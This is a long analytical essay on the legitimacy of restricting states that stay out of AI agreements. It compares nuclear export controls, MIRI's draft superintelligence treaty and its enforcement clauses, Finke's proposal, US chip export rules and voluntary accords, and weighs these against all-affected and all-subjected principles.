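India took part in negotiating the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s and then refused to sign it. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had tested a weapon before 1967, so India could have joined only by renouncing nuclear weapons while five other countries kept theirs. India called this discriminatory. It fits the definition of a holdout because it took part in the talks and declined the result, but the treaty gave those five countries better terms.

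In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Other governments feared that ordinary nuclear trade could spread the bomb. Seven supplier countries began meeting in private, agreed on common export rules, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the United States later stopped sending fuel. From 1992 the group required almost every country outside the five recognised nuclear powers to open all its nuclear facilities to international inspection before it could buy from its members. India refused, and neither it nor any other buyer had a vote on these rules.

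The controls slowed India's nuclear power programme. India had little uranium of its own, and by 2008 its reactors were running at around half capacity. But the controls did not stop India from building weapons. It learned to build its own reactors and fuel plants, and in 1998 it tested five more devices, which Pakistan answered with its own tests. In the 2004 debate on Resolution 1540, India's delegate complained that export controls had often denied technology to "responsible nations which play the game by the rules". The controls may still have discouraged countries with less determination or fewer engineers, but it is hard to know which governments would otherwise have built a bomb.

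In 2005 the United States dropped its opposition to civil nuclear trade with India because it wanted India as a partner. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, continue its voluntary halt to nuclear testing and control its exports as the supplier countries did. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 45 member governments decided by consensus, exempted India from its rule that buyers must accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand had objected until almost the end of the negotiations. India could then buy fuel and reactors without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up any weapons.

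Supporters of the waiver said it brought more of India's reactors under inspection than 34 years of refusing it nuclear trade had. Critics replied that it rewarded India for staying out and was unfair to countries that had given up the bomb in return for the same trade. The critics seem to have the better case on fairness. Under the Montreal Protocol, an outsider had to meet the full standard before members would trade with it, while India met only the parts it chose.

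### Withholding help and forbidding conduct

| Regime | Danger alleged | Who decided | Pressure on outsiders | What outsiders were offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 2(6) | War | Security Council | Sanctions or force where peace requires | A hearing without a vote; membership |
| Resolution 1540 | Terrorists with weapons of mass destruction | Security Council, after an open debate | A duty to pass and enforce laws | Technical help; no duty to join treaties |
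| Montreal Protocol | Loss of the ozone layer | The parties | Bans on trade in the chemicals | Trade for those that comply; delays and funds for poorer members |
| Fish Stocks Agreement | Overfishing | Regional organisations | No access to the fish | Membership, or access by following the rules |
| Nuclear suppliers' rules | Spread of the bomb | The suppliers | No fuel, reactors or technology | Trade in return for full inspection; a waiver for India |

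The law treats refusing to trade with a state differently from ordering it to stop an activity. A state is generally free to choose its trading partners unless it has promised otherwise, for example in a trade agreement, so the third-state rule does not prevent treaty members from refusing to sell chemicals or reactors to outsiders. Ordering an outsider to stop requires its consent or a Security Council decision, because an order claims authority over it. Nozick's example of the borrowed bus supports the same distinction.

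The distinction is weaker when members withhold something that isn't theirs. The fish of the open ocean belong to nobody, so denying a country access to them is close to forbidding it to fish. Pressing other suppliers to refuse also goes further than withholding one's own goods, and if every supplier refuses, the effect on the buyer can be much the same as a ban. That matters for controls on AI chips because only a few countries can make the most advanced ones. An outsider cut off in this way could reasonably ask for more than to be left alone, such as the renewed access to trade that the Montreal Protocol offers outsiders who meet its standard.

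The five regimes are too few and too different to show what would work on a state that refuses to join. Trade pressure seems to have been most effective when outsiders wanted the trade more than the forbidden activity, and when members kept to the same limits. It was least effective against governments that thought their security was at stake. India accepted decades of expensive isolation, and North Korea has accepted far worse. A government that sees frontier AI as the key to its defence would probably behave more like them than like one with only a commercial interest at stake, such as making refrigerators.

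Members that found withholding too weak would have to ask the Security Council to forbid the work. The United States and China could again veto any order against themselves in return.

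## How draft AI treaties and chip controls treat states that stay out

The most explicit draft of an AI treaty would let a single member, as a last resort, bomb a non-member's data centre without waiting for the UN Security Council. The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence until somebody knows how to build it safely. Its researchers think that could take decades.

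The first version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters offer it as an illustration and admit that they are not well versed in international law.

### The limits on training and chips

Engineers measure the size of a training run by counting floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The draft treaty would ban runs of more than 10^24 operations. Anyone planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 would have to report it in advance to the treaty's agency, which could refuse or pause it. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would have covered it.

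The other main limit is on hardware. Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a facility that inspectors can monitor. Each H100 can perform roughly a quadrillion operations a second. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's November 2025 version, 16 of these chips would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Somebody with fewer chips could therefore hardly carry out a banned run in secret. The exact threshold is a guess. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the draft while it was still in progress, Scher (2025) put it at eight.

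The cap alone would not limit AI abilities for long. Each year, better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third of what it was the year before. At that rate, a training run at the cap would, in little more than two years, match one that uses ten times as much computation today. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, though the drafters concede that such restrictions would normally be a bad idea.

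### What non-members would lose

Under Article I, members would give up developing superintelligence and would "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other members to prevent its development in non-member states. No member would have to take such measures itself, according to MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026.

"For the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth", the draft treaty would bar non-members from owning large numbers of AI chips and from doing the AI work that it allows members to do under supervision. Members would need the agency's authorisation to sell AI chips to a non-member, and the agency would refuse by default. They would also need authorisation to sell a non-member other advanced chips, including the processors in most phones and laptops. A strict agency could therefore damage a non-member's whole economy, not only its AI industry.

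In the notes to the November 2025 version, the drafters present access to chips as a reason to join. People in non-member states could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states, though the drafters suggest members could end this too if necessary. Renting would partly provide the compensation Nozick required, since a non-member's hospitals could run existing AI without owning the chips.

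Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to sign because of its disputed status. The draft proposes treating it as nuclear inspectors do. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but allows inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. This is sensible, but oddly the draft does not offer a similar arrangement to every outsider, as the Montreal Protocol did. A country willing to accept inspections under MIRI's treaty but not its other terms would depend on the discretion of the treaty's agency. None of the fifteen articles sets out how a state may join, so an excluded state would have no guaranteed way in.

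### When members could use force

Article XII of the draft would let any member take "Protective Actions" on "credible evidence" that a state, whether or not it belongs to the treaty, is trying or about to try to develop superintelligence in violation of the limits. Except in an emergency, members would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, they could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy them by military force.

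The draft includes some safeguards. The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the member could not use it to take territory or change a government. The member would have to state publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop, though it could delay the statement for security reasons. Other members would promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression.

How members may respond to a non-member's AI project depends largely on whether it counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it also has members assume that any unauthorised training above the limits is aimed at building it. Suppose a non-member government buys 1,000 H100s, for about $31 million at 2025 prices, and spends five weeks training a model in its national language with 3 × 10^24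 operations. Hardly anyone would expect such a model to destroy humanity, and the drafters say they set the cap below the level at which they expected AI to be dangerous. Members could still treat the project as an attempt at superintelligence. The requirement of proportionality ought to rule out bombing it, but the government would be relying on the restraint of states that had already assumed it was trying to build superintelligence.

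Strikes on non-members also raise a legal problem, because a state cannot violate a treaty it never joined. Article XII is a promise among members not to object to one another's strikes. It cannot give them a new right against a non-member, so a strike's legality depends on whether self-defence already permits it. The drafters interpret the right of self-defence more loosely than most lawyers do.

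A member could leave the treaty on twelve months' notice. Under Article XV it would first have to hand over its large groups of chips and its chipmaking equipment, or make them unusable, and it would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. The drafters had North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in mind. These terms are easier to defend than the treatment of a holdout, since the departing state agreed to them when it joined. But they would leave it with fewer chips than a state that had never signed, which gives a wary government a reason never to join.

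### From a conference of members to two governments

In the first version, every member has one vote in a Conference that sets overall policy. The Conference also elects ten of the fifteen members of an Executive Council, choosing them from across the world's regions. The permanent members of the Security Council hold the other five seats, without a veto. Most decisions need only a majority, so the ten elected members could outvote the great powers.

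The November 2025 version removed most of this.

| | First version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets policy | A Conference of all members | The Executive Council |
| Who sits on the Council | Five permanent and ten elected members | The United States and China at first |
| How the Council decides | Mostly by majority | By consensus |
| Who must accept an amendment | Every member | The Council |
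| Who approves runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors on site, in writing |
| Who pays | All members | Members of the Council |

Articles I, XII and XV hardly changed. Members would have the same powers over outsiders as before, but two governments would now supervise their use.

The drafters reason that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that a small Council can change the rules quickly as the technology changes. They are probably right that neither country would let thirteen other governments vote on the future of its leading companies. The Council could later admit other powerful states, and it could invite selected members to its discussions. According to MIRI, however, it might "perhaps ultimately" consist of the two countries alone. The abstract of *An International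 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in the July 2026 conference proceedings still describes a coalition led by the United States and China.

Ordinary members would give up a good deal under this arrangement. If France joined, it could not train a medium-sized model without the written approval of American and Chinese inspectors. It could recommend amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. France would have access to chips that a non-member lacked, but no more of a vote than the non-member. Someone who holds the all-subjected principle should therefore object on behalf of many members as well as outsiders.

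MIRI's researchers have described the treatment of holdouts in different tones. Scher said that states that stayed out and pursued dangerous AI might have to be treated "like pariah states", as North Korea is. The November 2025 version of the draft predicts that a coalition led by the two powers would attract nearly all other states, using sanctions where necessary, and could "sufficiently suppress" dangerous development elsewhere. By May 2026 MIRI was describing an effort to persuade the holdouts, though the draft's enforcement powers were the same.

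### How the draft fares against the five premises

The draft appeals to a risk to everyone. Its preamble refers to "the deaths of all people", and its authors argue that superintelligence would threaten every state wherever it was built. Members would also stop their own frontier training, so a holdout could not complain that they were doing what they forbade it to do. The draft therefore meets the symmetry objection better than most proposals.

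A non-member could complain that members had stopped while they were ahead. Members could keep running the models they already had, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10^24 operations. India objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason. The complaint is weaker for AI, because developers have openly released many of these models and a non-member could run them too. Still, a country without a strong model of its own would lose the chance to make one.

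Premise 1 is convincing for a very large training run by a holdout, but much less so for the language model in the example above. The drafters could reply that nobody can predict what a new system will be able to do, so a limit has to leave a wide margin. That justifies a low cap and an early demand for inspection, but not a presumption that whoever exceeds the cap is trying to build something that could kill everybody.

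On premises 2 and 3, the draft treats the world as having a claim to safety, not to a say in the holdout state's decision. Premise 4 then rests on self-defence. That argument is strongest against a training run that could escape control while under way. It is weakest against a research group, though Article XII also covers such groups if their banned research is aimed at superintelligence.

The draft does worst on premise 5. Any member may act on its own reading of the evidence, and the Council reviews the action only afterwards. Only members may raise a dispute, so a non-member could not complain under the treaty that a strike was unjustified. A friendly member might complain on its behalf, but the draft gives the target no right to present evidence. In the first version, a state that had carried out a strike could vote on it if it sat on the Council, though the other members might outvote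 it. The later version requires consensus, so the United States could block a finding against an American strike. The treaty would therefore protect the bias that worried Locke.

The drafters have reason to move fast because AI can advance quickly. But they already give a member accused of breaking the rules 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. They chose these deadlines hoping that other members would wait for a ruling before using force. Members could allow a non-member the same five days, except in a real emergency, with very little downside.

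### Finke's looser treaty

Finke also starts from a danger to all humanity, but his treaty between the NATO countries and China would intrude much less on states that stay out. It has no counterpart to Article XII, and Finke assumes that members cannot switch off each other's chips. Members would keep the agreement mainly because breaking it would hurt their reputations.

The two proposals differ most in what happens when a holdout catches up. Members of MIRI's treaty would try to stop it. Members of Finke's treaty could leave and stay ahead, and he says he would not recommend a withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. His approach respects the holdout's independence, but it might be worse for everyone else because the leading states could start racing again. Someone in Kenya who cared mainly about surviving might prefer MIRI's treaty, even though Kenya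 would have little influence over it.

Under Finke's plan, only members would vote on the conditions for raising the cap on computing power, although raising it too early would endanger people everywhere. A new organisation would propose these conditions during the agreement's five-year term, and they would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

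By the all-affected principle, non-members should have a say in that decision. Finke gives weight to sovereignty, but he means that of the states that sign. He therefore accepts premise 1 in his proposal but does not go on to premise 2. If the danger gives members a claim over the holdout's work, it also gives the holdout, and every country with no AI industry, a claim over when members relax their own limits.

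Finke expects members to press other states to sign but does not say how. Members would need premises 4 and 5 to justify forcing a holdout to stop, but would hardly need them if they used only diplomacy and offers of trade, since nobody would be overruling the holdout.

### American chip controls

The United States already restricts other countries' access to AI chips on its own authority, through licences issued by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns remote access, in which a company uses chips in a data centre abroad without importing them.

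Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold.

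That is some 47 times higher than MIRI's line for monitoring chips. On MIRI's assumptions about how efficiently chips run, a Chinese company could stay just below the American threshold and still finish a run of 10^24 operations in about 15 days. So the rule would be a poor way to keep everyone below a safe limit, but that is not its purpose. When it announced the rule, BIS (2026) said that it wanted to stop companies getting round existing controls and to protect US national security. It also described the United States as the global leader in the technology and did not mention a danger to humanity. (The announcement refers to "super intelligence" chips, but this is the administration's term for AI in general.)

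Guidance from May 2026 confirmed that an earlier licence requirement for advanced chips covers the foreign subsidiaries of companies based in embargoed countries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with a US parent company are exempt as long as the exporter reports the sale. A training run in Malaysia is equally dangerous whether the company's head office is in Beijing or Seattle, so an argument from risk to everyone could not justify this distinction. A concern for American security could justify it, because Washington can supervise an American company more easily.

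The US government has also loosened controls when it suited American interests. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to China and Macau. Among other conditions, BIS (2026) required that the sales not use up factory capacity that American customers needed. The government presumably would not have set that condition if it thought the chips might help destroy the world.

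None of this makes the controls wrong. Refusing to sell chips, like the owner taking back the bus in Nozick's example, does not need the reversal to justify it. But the November rule also covers resale between foreign companies and changes of use after the chips have left the United States, which is more like selling someone a bus and then deciding which passengers he may carry. Data centres that already serve the listed customers on a significant scale have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This is still mostly a threat to stop selling, but a company that depends on American chips will find it hard to resist.

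If American officials defended the controls with the all-affected principle, the argument would fail for several reasons. The controls mainly target China, which is a likely founder of any agreement and has not refused to join one, since none exists yet. Frontier AI work continues in the United States, so the symmetry objection applies in full. The public may comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect, but nobody outside the United States had a say in making it. Malaysia and Brazil are closer to states that were excluded than to states that refused to join.

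The controls have given officials experience in tracking chips, and a future treaty could still use the same systems to enforce a limit that applied to everyone. But if China had spent years as the target of American controls, it might suspect that a treaty based on them was another attempt to hold it back.

### Two voluntary accords

Governments and companies have also made promises that apply only to those who make them. On 9 November 2026 six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta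 did not sign.

The Paris Call's promise of shared alerts makes sense mainly if an incident in one country can endanger people in others, so the Call at least fits premise 1. It imposes nothing on those who stay out. A state that declines to sign misses an occasional warning but keeps its chips, so the Call does not depend on the other four premises. It also gives people at risk no protection from a developer that does not want to take part.

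The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments that companies made to President Trump on 29 September. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

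If the companies keep these promises, people abroad will be safer too, but those people have no part in writing the standards and no way to enforce them. The Accord does not restrict any other country, but it weakens the case for doing so, because the United States now requires licences for foreign companies' access to its chips while relying on promises from the companies that are furthest ahead. A state that stays out could fairly ask for the promises to become binding before it accepts a limit on its own AI development.

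## Including everyone, or restricting first and including later

MIRI's later draft would let two governments supervise limits on AI for the whole world, and Finke's treaty would leave the cap to NATO and China. Someone who accepts that frontier AI endangers everybody could object to both, because if the danger gives everybody a claim over its development, a few governments cannot exercise that claim by themselves.

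### Why the claim might belong to everyone

Suppose ten families share a well, and one of them starts storing drums of solvent beside it. Any family may roll the drums away if they are about to leak, because each has its own right not to be poisoned. But the families may disagree about how far from the well anyone should keep chemicals. All ten should make that rule, including the family that owns the drums, and three of them cannot make it for the rest just because they met first.

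Members of an AI agreement would want to do both. Stopping a training run that could easily kill everyone is like moving the drums. Choosing a cap, deciding when to raise it and sharing out the permitted computing power are like making the storage rule. A danger to everyone gives members no more authority to make those decisions than it gives Kenya or the holdout.

Capping a holdout's work would also give its people a new claim to a say under the all-affected principle, because they would lose something through a decision they had no part in. If members enforced the cap, they would also be coercing those people, who would then have a claim under the all-subjected principle too. The all-subjected principle is especially awkward for members, because it gives the holdout a claim over their rules but gives members no claim over the holdout's laboratories.

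Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, offers the members a reply. If somebody insists on entering her apartment, she or the police may force him to stay out, and it would be absurd to say he should first have had a part in her decision. The example fits a holdout whose project is plainly reckless. It fits less well when the danger is uncertain, because people agree on the boundaries of an apartment but not on how much risk from AI is too much.

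Valentini considers a similar objection, that people should help settle disputed rights before anyone enforces them against them. She doubts that this would protect their autonomy, because people who lose the vote must still live by a rule they think is wrong. But she accepts that taking part can express people's equal status and help them see the institutions as their own. These are good reasons to consult a holdout, but not to let it decide the outcome.

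Valentini also describes a complaint that neither principle explains. As an Italian living in Britain in 2016, she minded being excluded from the referendum on leaving the European Union more than being excluded from the US presidential election, although she thought the American result mattered more to her. One reason was that she had moved to Britain relying on rights that came with EU membership, and the British were changing the deal without her. A country that had built data centres on the understanding that it could keep buying chips might make the same complaint if members cut it off. Nozick would answer that nobody had promised it the chips, and Valentini admits that the implied contract in her own case is open to dispute.

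### A world tier, or the institutions we have

In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin sketches a possible body for everyone. It would be a tier of government above the state, with authority only over matters that states cannot or will not handle well. People would elect its representatives if those matters affected them across borders or if another state's laws bound them. The aim is to stop states from doing things to outsiders without giving them a proper say. The tier would cover a holdout's largest training runs and an American rule about whom a Malaysian company may sell its chips to. How a hospital uses AI would remain a local matter.

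Goodin would give each person one vote because, although people have unequal stakes in any single decision, the differences should roughly balance out over a wide range of decisions. He notes that this may not work for a body with one special purpose, such as a school board or a water board. A body that dealt only with frontier AI would also have a single purpose. Everyone has the same life to lose, but a holdout's citizens might expect most of the profits, and a sick person might hope for a cure. Votes in proportion to stakes could reflect these differences, but Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes to get more votes. Governments surely would too.

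The body could avoid the problem by taking on trade, climate and many other issues. But it would then take far longer to build, and it would worry anyone who shares Stilz's concern for self-government.

Valentini thinks it is a mistake to look for one principle that settles who should decide. A university can let a whole department choose a new colleague or leave it to a small committee, and which is better depends on the department. For AI, the relevant considerations would include survival, the equal standing of peoples, technical skill and the need to keep some information secret. Feasibility also matters. Valentini does not think the United States wronged her by leaving her out of its election, because giving a vote to everyone the election affected would be completely impractical. Members could say the same about a world vote on AI. But 96 states managed to address the judges in the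 climate case, so members could hardly call it impossible to listen to other governments before fixing a cap.

Macdonald (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Global Political Legitimacy*, takes a third approach, which starts from the institutions that already govern and includes people in the ones that have a real capacity to advance their interests. A company may consult the people living near its factory, for instance, but this is often little more than public relations, because the company exists to do something else. The neighbours may gain more from a new regulator that can put pressure on the company. By this standard, Kenya would gain more from a small say in a body with inspectors than from a seat in a forum that cannot stop anybody.

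A holdout's people also want to survive, so a council that was good at preventing disasters would serve them in at least that respect. Members might argue that they need not offer the holdout a seat because it would gain nothing from a council meant to stop its project, but that seems too convenient, particularly when members would be the judges of the holdout's interests. Macdonald concedes that starting from existing institutions can leave injustice in place and even strengthen it. This is a serious problem for AI because the most effective institutions belong to the states that are already ahead.

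### The UN's call for a framework

The nearest thing to a plan for including everyone came from the November 2026 summit in Barbados. According to allAfrica, Guterres wants governments to discuss a framework that would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying it. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and common ways to verify the risks, Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

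Guterres objects both to the danger and to how governments and companies are making these decisions. In Geneva in July, he complained of an experiment on the world's societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). In Shanghai the same month, he said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or companies" (UN News' *Guterres*, 2026). His position is close to the rival conclusion.

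Guterres has asked for something more modest. His list includes no cap and no power to stop a project, and EconoTimes reports that national approaches could still differ. A holdout could therefore join the framework, let outsiders test its systems and go on building them. But if the testers were independent and most governments trusted them, the world would have an assessment of the danger from people whom neither the members nor the holdout had appointed. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to see the plan through.

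Other speakers at the summit preferred quicker remedies. The French President, Emmanuel Macron, argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call, which would put pressure on everyone who had not accepted them voluntarily. According to allAfrica, Mottley wanted buyers of AI to be able to cut off a foreign company's models in an emergency, and sellers to accept this as a condition of sale. This power would protect a small state without requiring a vote in any council, though it would be little use against a system that had already escaped its developer's control.

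### One vote among 193

Suppose all 193 members of the UN sit in an inclusive body and vote on whether to stop a holdout's project. The holdout has 50 million of the world's 8 billion people. Its influence over the decision depends on the voting rule.

| Rule | What it takes to stop the project | When the holdout's own vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of states | 97 votes | Only if the others split 96 to 96 |
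| Two-thirds of states | 129 votes | Only if exactly 128 others want to stop it |
| Majority by population | Just over 4 billion people | Almost never, with 0.6 percent of the votes |
| Unanimity | 193 votes | Always |

Under the first three rules, a body determined to stop the holdout will do so, and the outcome will be the same as if the members had acted without the holdout. Under unanimity, the holdout can block any limit on itself, and so can everybody else. Even if each of the 193 states had an independent 99 percent chance of accepting a given limit, the chance that all would accept it would be only about 14 percent.

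A unanimity rule protects different states depending on what is allowed when there is no agreement. If states may build whatever they like until everyone agrees on a limit, the rule favours any state that refuses to agree. If nobody may exceed a cap until everyone agrees to raise it, the rule favours the most cautious state, and the cap binds members too. Neither default is neutral, so members and holdouts would probably argue first about which one to adopt.

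Including the holdout under any workable rule therefore gives it a voice but does not secure its consent. A voice can still be useful, as when governments outside the Security Council won changes to Resolution 1540 before the vote. Members will also find it harder to misdescribe the holdout's project when its scientists are in the room to correct them.

A vote does not by itself create a duty to obey, either. Valentini imagines that your neighbours hold a referendum on an expensive scheme to beautify the streets. You could vote but don't, and the scheme passes. It still seems wrong to say that you must pay. A holdout that lost a vote on the cap could likewise deny that it must comply. The reply has to be that the holdout's project endangers people, which would be true whether or not it had voted. Where the project is not very dangerous, the holdout's seat in the body does little to justify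 the limit.

### Polluters who outvote their victims

Including everyone can also fail to protect the people in danger. In Stilz's example, factories in Peru pollute Bolivia, and about 30 million Peruvians would vote together with 10 million Bolivians on how to limit the pollution. If nearly all the Peruvians want to protect the industry and its jobs, they will win by almost three to one. Each Bolivian's vote would have to count about three times as much as a Peruvian's for the two sides to tie.

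The United States and China together have only a little over a fifth of the world's population, so they could not outvote everyone else as the Peruvians do. But they could win other countries' votes by offering cheap access to their systems, and an inclusive body might then approve the kind of work that the reversal is supposed to prevent.

Stilz suggests an international commission might treat the Bolivians more fairly. It would represent the people affected and let them contest or appeal its decisions, but would not give them a vote. She thinks worldwide democracy would work badly at present, because voters in the Netherlands and the Central African Republic know little about life in each other's countries, and most people put their own compatriots first.

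This worry applies more to AI's benefits than to its dangers. A Dutch voter does not need to know much about Central Africans to know that they do not want to die. She would need to know much more to judge how badly they need what a new system might provide. A commission could learn this by asking them. But someone would have to appoint the commission, and if the members did so alone, the holdout would see little difference between the commission and the members. Stilz mentions a guaranteed share of places for non-Western states as one possible safeguard.

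In her other example, people lose their independence through a vote. Stilz takes the American occupation of part of Germany in 1945 to have been just. She imagines that the United States then annexed its zone and held a referendum in which Germans and Americans had equal votes. Annexation won, almost entirely on American votes. Everyone affected had a vote, but the result was plainly not legitimate.

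Members could do something similar by inviting a holdout into a body where they held most of the votes. If the body voted to run the holdout's schools or take over its computer industry, the holdout's seat would not make that acceptable. A limit on very dangerous training runs is different. Stilz thinks a self-governing people may be forced to submit to global institutions only to secure basic justice for others. She also thinks a government may coerce dissenters if no workable arrangement could accommodate them and still do what justice requires. Scotland can run its own schools without endangering England, but no arrangement could keep other countries safe while one carried on with a project that could kill everyone.

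A holdout therefore has a weaker complaint when outvoted on a serious danger than when outvoted on its own affairs. So an inclusive body's powers matter about as much as its membership, and its founders would need to limit those powers to dangers that cross borders.

### Who would speak for whom

The seats would go to governments, and some governments do not represent their people. Stilz does not require elections, but a government that jails people for discussing the matter cannot claim that they formed their commitments freely. By this test, several governments in the body would speak mainly for themselves.

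Leaving dictatorships out would not help much. A body without China could not limit frontier AI, and people living under an excluded dictatorship would have neither a vote of their own nor a government to argue for them. Warren, in the same volume as Goodin, points out that people can also have influence through legal standing or advocacy groups, both of which can sometimes work across borders. The body could let exiles, scientists and campaigners give evidence, although a harsh government might punish those who did.

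Governments may also not be making the important decisions. allAfrica quotes Guterres as saying that power is moving from states "to a small number of companies and persons". The body could limit companies' work without giving them votes, but the governments where they are based would have to enforce its decisions, and some of those governments may prefer to rely on promises.

Future generations have an enormous amount to lose from extinction, but they cannot take part in decisions about the risk. Lagerspetz concludes that the all-affected principle does not cover them. We could appoint someone to speak for their interests, but he does not count this as participation, because people who do not yet exist cannot choose their representative or dismiss a bad one. He thinks this might still improve the decisions.

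An advocate for future people would not always favour caution. They could oppose a project because it might prevent those people from existing, or support it because it might cure diseases those people would otherwise have. The advocate would be guessing, and whoever appointed them could choose someone likely to guess the way the appointer wanted. A fixed limit on irreversible risks would protect future people more reliably than an advocate would, but people alive today would have to set that limit too.

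Someone must still decide who belongs to the body. Lagerspetz explains that a vote cannot settle this, because somebody would first have to decide who may take part in that vote, and so on without end. Starting from the UN's membership would avoid the regress but leave out Taiwan and its chip factories. The founding body may not need a perfect beginning if it can later admit people whom it wrongly left out. Macdonald's advice to start from existing institutions fits this approach, provided that the founders do not keep the power to decide who comes in.

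### Conditions for acting first

An inclusive body would take years to build, and the harm may come sooner. A middle position would let a limited group restrict dangerous work now, until a wider body can take over, on conditions that make the restriction easier to justify to those outside the group. The order that France ignored in 1973 is a partial model, since the judges told France to stop testing without deciding who was right. The group would have much less authority than a court, because a holdout would never have agreed to let the group judge it, and the conditions would have to make up for some of that difference.

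Members would have to accept the same limits as the holdout, under the same inspectors, or the symmetry objection would apply in full. Members might ask for an exemption so that their scientists could study how to control advanced AI. That research is needed, but members could pass off almost any training run as safety research. A joint laboratory open to the holdout's scientists would allow the research with less room for abuse. Without equal limits, the restriction would look like a monopoly, and it is hard to see how the other conditions could make that acceptable.

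Any state that accepted the limits should be able to join, with a vote. A government might join only to obtain chips and then leave, but members could reduce this risk by sending chips only to monitored data centres. Making membership worth having is harder. In the fisheries, latecomers could find that earlier members had already divided the catch. An AI agreement could avoid this by reserving perhaps a fifth of the permitted computing power for states that join later. It should also reopen its terms at fixed dates, because the right to sign a finished document would not satisfy an excluded state.

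If Nozick is right about the epileptic driver, members would owe the holdout's people compensation where the limits put them at a disadvantage. That compensation could be computing power. According to Xinhua, participants at the Barbados summit wanted governments, businesses and philanthropists to give countries a basic level of it through shared regional pools of chips. Members could pay into the pools and let the holdout's hospitals and universities use them. Countries that never threatened anyone would benefit equally, so no government would gain by starting a dangerous project to be rewarded for stopping. Compensation would not address the holdout's other complaint, that nobody had listened to it.

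Members should also use the mildest measure that would work. If the holdout lets inspectors see its safety tests and they find the precautions adequate, members have no reason to cut off its chips. If refusing to sell chips is enough, they have no reason to sabotage a data centre. But a holdout could finish a training run in a few weeks while members tried one mild measure after another, so they should choose the mildest measure that would work in the time available, without having to try every milder one first. If members ignored a project for three years and then claim that only force would work in time, they should have to explain why the matter became so urgent.

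An expiry date is harder to get right. If the limits simply lapsed after five years, every developer would prepare to race on the day they ended, and MIRI's researchers expect the danger to last for decades. It would be safer to let the members' authority expire but keep the limits in place while an inclusive body decided what to do next. Members could then delay creating that body, though, since nothing would change if they did. One remedy would be to halve the members' own cap for each year they were late. A state that had not joined might then stall to hold its rivals back, so the penalty should not apply if members had made that state a genuine offer to take part. It is doubtful that great powers would ever accept such a penalty.

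The last condition is review by a body that hears the holdout. This body could work like the commission Stilz imagines, with rights to contest and appeal, and it could draw on the UN's scientific panel, which Guterres described to the Security Council as giving all countries the same evidence. If members say they cannot reveal how they learned about a secret laboratory, they could show that evidence to a few reviewers whom both sides trust, as some courts do with state secrets. The body would need the power to lift a restriction, since otherwise its review would be like the company's consultation with its neighbours. Together with equal limits, this condition does the most to answer the charge that members are judges in their own cause.

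### Restrictions that last and bodies that come late

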